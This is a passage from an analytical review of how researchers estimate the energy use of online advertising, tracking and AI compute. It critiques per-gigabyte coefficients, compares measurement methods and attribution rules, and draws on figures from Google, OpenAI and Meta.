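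In *Exploring Privacy and Security as Drivers for Environmental Sustainability*, Kayembe, Ben Guirat and Mühlberg (2024) compared three webmail services to test whether online services that emphasise privacy are usually greener. They say Gmail and Microsoft Outlook rely heavily on advertising and tracking, while Proton Mail uses neither and earns money from paid accounts.

An automated browser carried out simple tasks such as logging in, opening a message, replying and deleting. The researchers ran each task five times and measured the energy used by the computer and by its processor and memory, and the data sent and received. They repeated the tests with an ad blocker and with restrictions on cookies and tracking.

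Proton Mail used more energy than the others, particularly for memory, and Gmail used slightly less. If Proton Mail served as the baseline for Gmail, the residual on the user's computer would be negative. Gmail's advertisements and tracking code must use some energy, but the comparison doesn't show it because the two services also differ in other ways. Proton Mail encrypts messages end to end, and decrypting them on the user's computer probably explains part of the difference, though Kayembe and colleagues didn't test this.

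The ad blocker made no significant difference. Kayembe and colleagues adapted their method from *Client‐side energy and GHGs assessment of advertising and tracking* (Pesari, Lagioia and Paiano, 2023), which studied news websites, where advertisements are much more common. Webmail pages show few, so there was less to block. Kayembe and colleagues also suspect that webmail companies earn money from data they process on their own servers, where an ad blocker on the user's computer has little effect.

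Two features of the experiment could have hidden a real saving. The blocker uses energy, which the researchers didn't measure separately. They also inserted pauses so that each task took the same time on every service, which removed any benefit from faster loading. *Energy conservation with open source ad blockers* (Pearce, 2020) found that load times for popular websites fell by 11% with AdBlock+, 22.2% with Privacy Badger and 28.5% with uBlock Origin.

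Pearce treats time saved as electricity saved, which is true if people switch off their computers sooner. If they use the extra time to open more pages, the saving may vanish. Kayembe and colleagues assume the opposite with their pauses, that people spend the same time on a task however quickly it loads. With only five runs per task, ordinary variation between runs could also have hidden a small effect. The result doesn't show that advertising and tracking use no energy, and we can infer very little from it about the email companies' data centres.

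### Taking the purpose out of the same service

Many of these problems arise because the baseline is a different service. An alternative is to compare one service with and without its advertisements or tracking. For *A Scoping Review of Methods to Measure the Energy and Carbon Footprint*, Bonfils and Becker (2026) searched article titles on Google Scholar for studies of web tracking and advertising. They found 46 articles, kept 15 and sorted these into five methods. They don't claim that the list is complete.

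| Method | Papers | Baseline | What the difference or estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blocking | 8 | The same website with a blocker switched on | Blocked advertisements and trackers, minus the blocker's own energy |
| Rebuilt websites | 2 | A copy of the site without the code under study | The removed code and its effects on the rest of the page |
| Replayed advertisements | 1 | A blank browser page | The energy to display one advertisement |
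| Traffic analysis | 2 | Mastodon in one study; sorting of cookies in the other | Data traffic, which needs converting to energy |
| Estimates from the literature | 2 | None | Whatever the borrowed figures cover |

Ad blocking is the most common method, though four of the eight papers come from Khan and colleagues. For AlgorithmWatch's *How Does Personalized Online Marketing Affect Energy Consumption?* (2023), Andreas Meyer of TU Berlin used a program on a laptop to repeatedly open the homepages of about 200 of the most visited German websites, with and without an ad blocker. With the blocker on, pages took 14% less time to open and the laptop's processor used 10% less energy. The largest savings came from news and media sites.

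This experiment meets most of the premises. The website, the laptop and the task are the same in both conditions. The blocker uses some energy and may miss some advertisements, but both effects make the measured saving too small, which is consistent with a lower bound. The main danger is that the blocker removes something users want, such as an embedded video or a comment section. The 10% covers advertisements and tracking together, so it isn't a lower bound for either one alone.

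*Is your adblocker saving energy?* raises the possibility that a blocker could use more energy than it saves on a page with few advertisements, because it has to find the advertisements before it can remove them.

Khan and colleagues reported that browsers with built-in ad blockers reduced a computer's power consumption by up to 44% compared with ordinary browsers. This comparison brings back the original problem, because the browsers may differ in many ways besides blocking, and some of the saving could come from a more efficient browser. The 44% is also the largest saving they saw, whereas a lower bound needs the smallest saving that the evidence allows.

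Rebuilt websites offer more control. *Ten Years of Teaching Empirical Software Engineering* (2024) summarises a study by Petalotis and colleagues in which students chose nine popular web apps that contained both advertisements and analytics (code that records how people use a site). They made three versions of each: the full original, one without advertisements and one without analytics. An Android device loaded every version many times in Chrome and Opera while software estimated energy use from battery readings. Both advertisements and analytics significantly affected energy use.

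This study separates purposes more cleanly than the others because each purpose has its own baseline. It lacks a fourth version with neither advertisements nor analytics. Suppose removing advertisements saves 10 joules and removing analytics saves 6. If removing both saves 16, the separate savings can be added. If it saves only 13, then 3 joules depended on both being present, and adding the separate savings would count them twice.

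Puhtila and colleagues tested analytics differently, by building a website and running it with no analytics tools, then with one, five and ten. They measured the computer's power directly while a program moved between pages, scrolled and submitted a form. Varying the number of tools lets researchers see whether ten use ten times as much energy as one or share some of the work. But a website built for an experiment may not resemble the ones people use.

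González-Cabañas and colleagues went further by measuring advertisements separately from websites. They collected around 25,000 advertisements by crawling a thousand popular sites, and about 500 more from people's ordinary browsing. They measured the energy a browser used to open and close a blank page, then subtracted this from the energy it used to display one advertisement. The amount of data in an advertisement was irrelevant for estimating the energy needed to display it. Applying the result to a real page assumes that an advertisement takes the same energy to display when other things are on the screen.

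Eleven of the 15 papers measured only the user's device, and Bonfils and Becker found almost no measurements of the servers that deliver advertisements or process tracking data. They suggest extending the rebuilt-website method to servers. Researchers could run their own social network with tracking switched on and then off, and meter the same machines both times. This would satisfy most of the premises, but it would measure only the tracking system the researchers had built. A company with the same log of clicks might use it to update one advertising model a week or a thousand models an hour, and the experiment couldn't show which.

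## Turning data traffic into data-centre energy

Bonfils and Becker's lower bound for X depends on both the traffic and their energy intensity coefficient of 0.0591 kWh/GB. If X's extra traffic uses less energy per gigabyte than that, the true emissions could be below the lower bound, even if the traffic measurement is accurate.

### Where the coefficient comes from

An analyst calculates an energy intensity coefficient by dividing the electricity a system used in a year by the data it carried that year. A network that used 50 million kWh and carried a billion gigabytes has a coefficient of 0.05 kWh/GB. Multiplying the coefficient by a service's traffic assigns the service a share of the electricity equal to its share of the traffic.

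The 0.0591 comes from Istrate, Tulus and colleagues (2024), in *The environmental sustainability of digital content consumption*, who estimated the environmental impact of an average person's time online. The supplement to an earlier version, *The role of digital content consumption in environmentally sustainable lifestyles*, explains how they derived it. For data centres, they took an existing estimate of the electricity all the world's data centres used in 2020, 196.2 TWh. They divided it by the data expected to leave data centres that year, 4.74 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes):

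196.2 billion kWh ÷ 4,740 billion GB = 0.0414 kWh/GB

The traffic figure is a 2018 projection by Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Cisco expected data centres to handle 17.1 zettabytes, 72% of which would stay inside the building. Dividing data-centre energy by all 17.1 zettabytes would have given 0.0115 kWh/GB, little more than a quarter of the paper's coefficient. Outbound traffic is a better match for what a browser receives, but it also includes data sent between data centres, and excluding that data would raise the coefficient.

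For the core network (the routers and optical equipment that carry data over long distances), Istrate and colleagues started from a 2014 figure of 0.02 kWh/GB and assumed that efficiency improved by 2% a year, which gives 0.0177 kWh/GB by 2020. They noted that earlier studies had assumed 12.5% or 20%, which would give 0.0090 or 0.0052. They called 2% conservative, which is right if the aim is to avoid understating the internet's footprint, but the cautious choice for a lower bound would have been the fastest plausible improvement.

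Published coefficients differ by orders of magnitude, largely because they cover different equipment and different years. *Assessing the Carbon Footprint of Virtual Meetings* (2026) lists values from 0.00002 kWh/GB for optical fibre to 0.1 for fixed networks, and from 0.14 to 0.26 for mobile networks. *Quantifying Carbon Emissions due to Online Third-Party Tracking* (2023) used 1.8 and 3.1 kWh/GB, from studies that also count equipment such as servers and users' computers. At 1.8 kWh/GB, browsing on X would have a corporate overhead of about 3,800 kilotonnes a year instead of 123 kilotonnes.

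Agreement between coefficients can also mislead. Bonfils and Becker pointed out that theirs is close to an older value of 0.052, but acknowledged that the older value was ten years out of date and excluded data centres. *Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission* (Aslan, Mayers and colleagues, 2017) estimates 0.06 kWh/GB for fixed networks in 2015 and finds that the figure was halving about every two years. David Mytton, in *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon*, gives 0.0065 for 2020 and complains that people copy the 0.06 without adjusting it. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for software that spreads jobs among data centres, still uses 0.06 by default for the network. The three similar coefficients describe different equipment in different years, so their closeness is not evidence that any of them is right for X.

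### The X result in gigawatt-hours

At 445 g of CO₂e per kWh, Bonfils and Becker's total of 123.9 kilotonnes corresponds to about 278 GWh of electricity a year. Data centres account for 0.0414 of the 0.0591, so they use about 195 GWh of this and the core network uses 83 GWh. Correcting the apparent error in the posting calculation raises the total to about 349 GWh, including 244 GWh in data centres. The tracking estimate of 14.9 kilotonnes corresponds to about 33 GWh, including 23 GWh in data centres.

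The 195 GWh is calculated from data traffic, not measured at servers. Browsing on X produces about 4.7 billion gigabytes of corporate overhead a year, which is 0.1% of the 4.74 trillion gigabytes in Istrate and colleagues' calculation. The coefficient therefore assigns X's overhead 0.1% of the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2020. That electricity also powered banking, company email and scientific simulations. A simulation that runs for a week and sends back one page of results uses a lot of electricity but adds almost no traffic, so it raises the coefficient for every gigabyte, including those that carry posts on X.

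Bonfils and Becker think their estimate is low mainly because it leaves out storing and analysing data. That is true only of the core-network part. The 0.0414 figure comes from data centres' total electricity use, so 70% of their estimate already includes a world-average amount of storage and processing for every gigabyte sent. The estimate is still too low if X does more processing per gigabyte than the average data centre, but they have no evidence on that.

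AI makes the problem worse. Suppose AI training had used an extra 50 TWh in 2020, the top of Kamiya and Coroamă's range for all AI in 2023, without changing outbound traffic. The data-centre coefficient would have been 0.0519 instead of 0.0414, and the estimate for X's overhead in data centres would have risen from 195 to about 245 GWh, even though X had changed nothing. If X itself had used 50 GWh to train a model, its traffic to users would have stayed the same, and the estimate would have changed only through a tiny shift in the world average.

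### Average and marginal energy

A coefficient of this kind is an average. Sending one gigabyte less saves only the marginal energy, which can be far smaller because much of the equipment's power use is fixed.

Take a router that draws 800 watts when it carries nothing and another 200 when it is full, at 1,000 GB an hour:

| Traffic | Power | Average energy per GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB an hour | 1,000 W | 1.0 Wh |
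| 500 GB an hour | 900 W | 1.8 Wh |
| 100 GB an hour | 820 W | 8.2 Wh |

When traffic falls by half, from 1,000 to 500 GB an hour, power falls by only 10%. This saves 100 Wh every hour, because the marginal energy is 0.2 Wh per gigabyte at every level of traffic. Multiplying the 500 GB reduction by the average of 1.0 Wh per gigabyte would give a saving of 500 Wh, five times too high.

These proportions are realistic for wired networks. Schien, Shabajee and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal allocation of fixed impacts in product systems* that fixed power makes up 80% or more of the maximum that such equipment draws. They tracked a router in the British telecoms company BT's network for five days. Its power hardly changed, but the average energy per gigabyte varied more than sevenfold because traffic rose and fell. Malmodin (2023) found much the same in a home in *Just measure it*. The power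 of a fibre modem and router typically changed by only about 1% with use, including streaming.

The average energy per gigabyte can also fall while total consumption rises. In the example, doubling the traffic from 500 to 1,000 GB an hour cuts the average from 1.8 to 1.0 Wh, but the router uses more power. *Energy consumption of data transfer* reports this effect in a model of whole networks, where higher video resolution increased total energy use but reduced the energy per gigabyte. *Assessing VoD pressure on network power consumption* (2023) objects to per-gigabyte figures because they describe efficiency, while only total consumption matters to the climate.

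Mytton notes that servers' power has come to follow their load more closely than a network's does, so a data centre with half the work to do could save a larger share of its energy than a network with half the traffic. But a server's load is computation, and the number of bytes it sends is a poor guide to that, particularly for video.

Malmodin's figures suggest that one service can use far less data-centre energy per gigabyte than the average. Netflix and Amazon Web Services, which rents servers to Netflix, report about 1.5 kWh per subscription a year. At 0.0414 kWh/GB, that corresponds to 36 GB, or about 15 hours of high-definition (1080p) streaming at Istrate and colleagues' estimate of 2.42 GB an hour. Most subscribers presumably watch far more than 15 hours a year. The reported figure may leave out some equipment that delivers the video, such as machines Netflix places inside internet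 providers' networks. Even so, the average coefficient probably overstates the data-centre energy of video by a wide margin.

### Sharing out a total or predicting a change

Life-cycle assessment is the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects, from mining the raw materials to disposing of the waste. An attributional assessment divides an existing total among the products responsible for it, while a consequential assessment predicts how the total would change if people did something differently.

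Suppose two services each send 500 GB an hour through the full router. An attributional assessment divides all 1,000 watts between them, and the average coefficient assigns 500 to each. A consequential assessment estimates the effect of closing one service, which would save 100 watts. The average coefficient would overstate that saving fivefold. The marginal figure can't be used to divide the total, because applying it to both services would account for only 200 of the 1,000 watts.

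Istrate and colleagues state that their assessment is attributional. They wanted to know how much of the internet's impact belongs to an average user, so using an average suits their purpose. Bonfils and Becker also take an attributional approach when they estimate the emissions attributable to X's corporate overhead, but they ask a consequential question when they compare how much different policies would cut emissions. The 278 GWh is an attributional estimate that counts every gigabyte equally. It isn't an estimate of how much energy the world would save if X became as light as Mastodon.

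Schien and colleagues find this mistake throughout the field. Consultants tell web designers that smaller pages will save 59 Wh in the network for each gigabyte avoided. A study of video calls claimed that a million people could prevent 9,023 tonnes of emissions a month by switching off their cameras during 15 one-hour calls. Schien and colleagues say both claims are wrong because network equipment would still draw almost the same power.

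### The dispute over per-gigabyte figures

Energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet criticised this use of traffic figures in a 2021 commentary in the journal *Joule*. In UC Santa Barbara's summary of the commentary, *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls*, Masanet compares data on a network to passengers on a train. Most of the energy moves the train itself, so doubling the passengers doesn't double the energy used.

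Koomey and Masanet also used figures from network companies, which Mytton reproduces. After 2016, data traffic more than tripled at Telefónica and Cogent, while energy use fell by 2.4% at Telefónica and by 50% at Cogent. Masanet, Koomey and others found a similar pattern in data centres, whose electricity use stayed nearly flat between 2010 and 2018 while internet traffic grew more than tenfold, according to the Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review*.

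Ignoring this led to some bad forecasts. Kamiya and Coroamă graded published estimates of data-centre energy by quality. All the studies in the lowest grade had extrapolated over time from proxies such as internet traffic, and their estimates for 2023 ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh. Estimates from studies in the high grade ranged from 210 to 440 TWh.

However, the company figures don't prove that extra traffic uses no additional energy. Both companies' equipment became more efficient over the same years, and their energy use might have fallen further if traffic hadn't grown. Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, makes the more careful claim that energy use doesn't necessarily grow with traffic, because it also depends on how fast efficiency improves.

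The main defence of per-gigabyte figures is that growing traffic eventually forces companies to build more. In their webmail comparison, Kayembe and colleagues accepted that much of a network's energy use is constant, but argued that more traffic leads to more equipment and so to higher emissions later. This is a good reason to reject a marginal energy of nearly zero over several years. It doesn't show that the long-run marginal figure equals the average, since new equipment may be more efficient than old, and traffic sent at off-peak hours doesn't require more capacity.

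Critics of the coefficient have proposed two replacements. David Mytton, Dag Lundén and Jens Malmodin set out the power model in a 2024 article, which Mytton, in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume*, presents as a more reliable way to calculate a network's energy use. The model separates the fixed part from the part that varies with traffic:

E = P_b × t + v × I_d

P_b is one subscriber's share of the network's fixed power and t is the time spent using it. The second term multiplies the data sent, v, by the small extra energy per gigabyte, I_d. If the fixed share is 5 watts and the extra energy is 1 Wh per gigabyte, an hour of video at 3 GB uses 5 + 3 = 8 Wh. Halving the data reduces this to 6.5 Wh, whereas a calculation based on average energy per gigabyte would reduce it to 4 Wh.

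Applying the power model to X would greatly reduce the residual. Bonfils and Becker assume that people spend the same time on X and Mastodon, so the fixed term is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction, leaving only the variable term. If fixed power makes up 80% of the core network's energy use, the 83 GWh they assign to the core network shrinks to about 17 GWh.

Schien and colleagues agree that the power model better describes what happens when traffic changes from moment to moment. But they object to how it divides the fixed power, which is most of the total. Neither the number of subscribers nor the number of gigabytes determines how much fixed power a core network draws. Operators choose equipment that can handle peak traffic, so Schien and colleagues think more of the fixed power should be assigned to traffic at peak times.

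Their method, causal allocation, divides a day's fixed energy use among the hours according to a function of each hour's traffic. For example, a router might use a fixed 800 Wh every hour and carry 100 GB in a quiet hour and 300 GB in a busy one. Dividing each hour's energy by its own traffic gives 8 Wh per gigabyte in the quiet hour and 2.7 in the busy one, which would reward companies for sending data when the network is fullest. Sharing the two hours' total of 1,600 Wh in proportion to traffic gives 4 Wh per gigabyte in both, which is the ordinary average coefficient. Sharing it in proportion to the square of the traffic gives 1.6 Wh per gigabyte in the quiet hour and 4.8 in the busy one.

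Schien and colleagues don't claim to know which function is right, and they tried theirs on data from a single router. The shares add up to the same 1,600 Wh whichever function they use, so the method is attributional. They say it can't estimate how much energy a change would save, which would require comparing how fast the network grows with and without the traffic in question. The method also needs hourly traffic data, which network companies would have to publish, so they expect most people to keep using a constant figure per gigabyte. There are already signs of this in advertising. Scope3, a company that measures the industry's emissions, stopped using the power model in October 2025 to match an industry framework, according to its *Data transfer* documentation.

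Mobile networks may be an exception to the criticism. In slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Jukka Manner argued that radio capacity is limited, that operators run their business on data volumes, and that the operators' energy use can be calculated directly from those volumes. This matters for X because Istrate and colleagues assume that smartphones account for 83% of the time people spend on social media, though many of those phones will be on home Wi-Fi. Bonfils and Becker's coefficient excludes mobile masts, home routers and the phones themselves. These omissions lower their total for X, which makes it safer as a minimum, but don't affect the 195 GWh in data centres.

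### Estimates for online advertising

In 2018 Pärssinen and colleagues made an early attempt to estimate the total energy use of online advertising across users' devices, networks and data centres. They took their figures from published studies and assigned energy to advertising according to its share of internet traffic. Bonfils and Becker point out in their review of methods that no earlier research had established that share, and that it is the least transparent part of the calculation. The estimate is proportional to the share, so it would double if advertisements made up 10% of traffic instead of 5%.

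González-Cabañas and colleagues found in 2023 that an advertisement's file size doesn't predict the energy needed to display it. A small file can contain an animation that keeps the processor busy for as long as the page is open, while a large photograph takes little work once it is on the screen. Bonfils and Becker conclude from this finding that the part of Pärssinen and colleagues' estimate covering users' devices may be invalid. González-Cabañas and colleagues did not test networks or data centres, so their finding doesn't change the uncertainty in those parts of the estimate.

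Bonfils and Becker criticise such conversions in the same review, when they discuss a study by Cucchietti and colleagues, who visited the million most popular websites and added up the bytes used by tracking cookies. They warn that multiplying those bytes by an energy coefficient, though tempting, is a flawed approach and would probably give misleading figures. They then describe their own study of X without repeating the warning, although its emissions estimates come from the same kind of multiplication.

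### When an average breaks the lower bound

To turn a lower bound on traffic into a lower bound on energy, the analyst must multiply it by the least energy that a gigabyte of that traffic could take. Unless every service uses the same energy per gigabyte, some use less than the average, and multiplying by the average gives too high a figure for those services.

Suppose a platform's residual is 100 GB, of which 95 GB are video and 5 GB are tracking data. In its data centres, video uses 0.005 kWh per gigabyte and tracking data uses 0.2 kWh per gigabyte, because the company analyses it heavily. The residual therefore uses 0.475 + 1 = 1.475 kWh. The average coefficient of 0.0414 kWh per gigabyte gives 4.14 kWh, nearly three times too much, so it fails as a lower bound on corporate overhead. For the tracking data alone, it gives 0.207 kWh, which is a valid lower bound but only about a fifth of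 the true figure.

These rates are invented, but the errors for X could plausibly run in the same direction. Its corporate overhead is probably mostly video and heavy page code, which servers can store once and send many times. Its tracking messages are tiny, and the data-centre energy they use depends on what X does with them afterwards. Bonfils and Becker's 195 GWh for corporate overhead in data centres may therefore be too high, and their 23 GWh for tracking may be too low.

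Istrate and colleagues give a range for each coefficient, with lowest values of 0.0310 for data centres and 0.0128 for the core network. Using these would reduce the browsing estimate by about 25%, from 277 to 206 GWh. Even 206 GWh wouldn't be a lower bound for X, because the range covers only uncertainty about the world average. Differences between services can be much larger than 25%, judging by Malmodin's figure for Netflix.

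The claim is weaker still if the energy "attributable to" an activity means the energy that would not be used without it. The relevant rate is then the marginal energy, which for the core network is at most about a fifth of the average in the short run. For data centres, it depends on how many servers X could switch off if it sent less data, which can't be determined from the traffic logs.

These objections don't refute Bonfils and Becker's more modest claim that surveillance capitalism has environmental consequences at all, because sending X's extra data must take some energy. To defend a particular number of gigawatt-hours as a minimum, they would need the lowest plausible energy per gigabyte on X's own servers.

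## What operators' own measurements say about purposes

X could work out how much energy it uses for each gigabyte it sends, because it knows which jobs run on its servers and can measure the power those servers draw. A large operator's software records which machines each job occupies and for how long. Multiplying each machine's power by that time and adding the results gives the job's energy.

Some electricity doesn't belong to any one job, so the operator needs a rule for sharing it out. Suppose a data centre's training jobs use 750 kWh in a day and its chatbot uses 250 kWh. Idle machines, kept on in case many people open the chatbot at once, use another 100 kWh. Cooling and power conversion add 10% to all of this, for a total of 1,210 kWh. If the operator shares the idle energy in proportion to what each purpose used, the chatbot's total is 302.5 kWh. If the operator assigns all the idle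 energy to the chatbot, because the machines are kept on for its users, the same meter readings give the chatbot 385 kWh, or 27% more.

Assigning the idle machines' energy to the chatbot seems fairer, but this rule is harder to apply if the company uses those machines for training jobs overnight. Storage energy is also hard to divide, because a disk full of click records draws about the same power whether one team reads it or five. The operator could split the disk's energy in proportion to how much data each team reads or how much each team asked to keep, with different results.

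### The energy of a Gemini prompt

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used job records to measure the energy of a text prompt in Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant. They first listed every model behind the assistant, including the supporting models that classify prompts, route them and score answers. They then looked up the jobs that ran these models and the machines assigned to those jobs, and collected readings from the machines' power supplies. Each machine has a host, with ordinary processors and memory, and one or more trays of accelerators. The calculation is

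energy per prompt = (power × time × PUE, summed over all machines and hours) ÷ number of prompts

The time includes periods when a machine was assigned to Gemini but idle. Google therefore attributes the energy of idle machines to the product they are assigned to, like the company that attributed its idle energy to the chatbot.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure that resembles a laboratory benchmark. It covers only the accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The table starts from that figure for May 2025 and adds the energy it leaves out, step by step.

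| What the figure includes | Added (Wh) | Total (Wh per prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accelerators in all data centres | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one for the same assistant in the same month. The host adds more energy use than idle machines and cooling combined, so an outsider who measured a graphics card and corrected only for the building's PUE would still miss much of the energy.

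Even the 0.24 Wh figure excludes data storage, model training, users' devices and networks outside Google. If a company keeps its users' prompts and later trains a model on them, this kind of figure doesn't include the energy for that training.

The 0.24 Wh is also a median. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. They chose this method because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they involve a lot of text or because they go to models on under-used machines. A median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. Suppose 60 prompts out of 100 go to a model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and 40 go to one that uses 2 Wh. Multiplying the median of 0.2 Wh by 100 gives 20 Wh, but the prompts used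 92 Wh. An outsider who subtracted 20 Wh from the site's electricity to estimate what was left for training would wrongly include 72 Wh of chatbot use in that estimate.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, so the earlier figure must have been about 8 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold to better use of the machines. If the decline has continued at a similar pace, the 2025 figure is a poor guide to Gemini's energy use per prompt in late 2026.

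### Training, experiments and inference

Companies publish much less about the energy of training. The large technology companies' annual reports give energy and emissions for the whole business. *Data Collection* (Joshi, 2025) compiles these reports and tries to correct their figures for offsets and certificates. Most of what outsiders know about how AI developers divide their compute comes from financial and capacity figures. The research group Epoch AI has done much of the work of assembling them.

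OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that research and development (R&D) took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and that the 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

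R&D includes far more than training the models that a company releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. About $500 million of this, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs also accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

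The R&D spending of the two Chinese companies comes from their listing documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of operations each model took to train by the chips' speed and an assumed utilisation, 15–35% for most training, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an assumed price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. One uncertain model can change the result a lot. Their estimate for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, runs from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 12%.

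If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training runs took about 5% of its compute spending that year, while R&D as a whole took about 50%. Its spending on "training" therefore differs about tenfold depending on the definition. The EU's definition would probably give a figure between these, since it includes compute used to generate private synthetic data.

Denain and Wu point out that a share of spending is different from a share of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Their share of electricity should lie between the two, because an idle chip still draws power, though less than a busy one.

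Anthropic's compute spending is larger and more recent, but harder to divide by purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Both figures are totals. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, but that may no longer be true, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year earlier, and serving that many more customers takes more inference.

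### Recommendation and advertising models

Much of the world's AI compute is used for things other than chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers of frontier AI together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Some of the rest runs recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. These models learn from records of what people clicked, watched and skipped, so the compute they use is the nearest thing to public evidence of how much compute it takes to process tracking data.

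Meta's split between frontier AI and its core business is the best studied. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 52% of Meta's working AI chips at the end of 2025 served Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division, and that the rest served the core business, mainly recommenders. The plausible range for the division's share is 33–81%, which Epoch AI itself describes as "vibe-sy". Epoch AI based the estimate partly on analysts' passing remarks in a podcast and partly on a research firm's model of where Meta's new chips went. It also had a 2025 statement by Meta that most of that year's capital spending would go to the core business, but that spending included things other than AI.

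The estimate also leaves out the chips Meta designs itself, which were relatively few in 2025. Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024) says these chips help run the models that rank and recommend advertisements. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Meta designed its MTIA 200 solely for ranking and recommendation, and that the newer MTIA 300 has the same focus. Counting Meta's own chips would raise the recommenders' share, and by more each year if Meta installs them in large numbers.

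Meta's working AI chips were equivalent to about 1.72 million H100s, so the 48% used for recommenders were equivalent to about 830,000. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for recent Nvidia chips, these would draw about 870 megawatts at full power. Meta has around three billion daily users, according to the podcast Semi Doped, so by this rough calculation the recommenders could use up to 7 Wh per user per day. With Epoch AI's range for the recommenders' share, the result is between 3 and 10 Wh.

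Bonfils and Becker's tracking estimate for X is only 0.25 Wh per daily user in data centres. The gap doesn't prove that their figure is too low, because X and Meta are different companies, no company runs its chips at full power all day, and much of a recommender's work is finding posts people want to see. But the models that learn from tracking messages could well account for a large part of X's computation, and a coefficient per gigabyte would miss most of what they use.

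Google's disclosures divide compute more by accounting category than by purpose. Its finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 served Google Cloud. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini and chips that Google rents to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, accounted for 46% of the total, with a range of 32–67%. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of DeepMind's work supports products such as search and advertising.

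Money spent on chips is a still weaker guide, because a company can change what the chips do. Meta expected capital spending of $115–135 billion in 2026 and attributed the growth to both its frontier AI division and its core business. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* quotes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg as saying that if breakthroughs take longer than hoped, the company will use the additional compute to improve recommendations and advertisements. In that case, classifying the machines by Meta's stated reason for buying them would misidentify their purpose.

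### One job, two purposes

When a job serves two purposes at once, job records can't show how to divide its energy between them. Meta's ranking models choose both posts and advertisements. On its second-quarter earnings call, Meta (2026) told investors that its AI spending was improving the apps for users and producing better results for advertisers, and the same computation could do both.

Take a platform that trains one model on its click records. Training uses 60 MWh, and the platform would need the model even if it ran only the feed or only the advertisements. Ranking the feed uses another 20 MWh and choosing advertisements another 10, so the total is 90. There are several defensible answers to how much of this belongs to advertising:

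| Method | Feed (MWh) | Advertising (MWh) | Sum (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Sharing by use | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Cost if run alone | 80 | 70 | 150 |

A purpose's incremental energy is what the platform would save by dropping that purpose and keeping the other. Without advertisements, the platform would still train the model for the feed, so it would save only 10 MWh. The incremental amounts add up to 30 MWh, so the 60 MWh of training is assigned to neither purpose.

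Sharing by use divides the training energy in proportion to how often the model runs for each purpose. If the model scores nine posts for every advertisement, advertising is assigned a tenth of the 60 MWh of training energy plus its own 10 MWh, for a total of 16 MWh. This is easy to calculate from server logs. But an advertisement may earn the company far more than a post, and the company may have built a large model mainly because of that revenue. Dividing by revenue could assign nearly all of the training energy to advertising.

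A purpose's Shapley value is the average energy it adds across every possible order of adding the purposes one at a time. Advertising adds 70 MWh if it comes first, because the platform has to train the model for it, and 10 MWh if the feed is already there, so its share is 40 MWh. The feed adds 80 MWh if it comes first and 20 MWh if it comes second, so its share is 50 MWh. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to decide which purpose came first.

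This method has drawbacks too. The analyst needs to know how much energy every combination of purposes would use, including combinations the company has never run, and ten purposes have over a thousand combinations. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the purposes. Suppose the company starts listing text posts and videos separately, each with 10 MWh of its own ranking. The three purposes now share the training equally at 20 MWh each, and advertising's total falls from 40 to 30 MWh, although every machine is doing what it did before.

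The top and bottom rows of the table are the most useful to an outsider who wants bounds, because it would be hard to defend attributing to advertising less than the 10 MWh it adds or more than the 70 MWh it would need alone. A regulator that wants to know how much energy a ban on advertising would save needs the 10 MWh figure. Bonfils and Becker's subtraction would also give 10 MWh if their baseline kept the same feed and dropped only the advertisements. Subtracting Mastodon's server energy would instead give the full 90 MWh, because Mastodon has no recommender.

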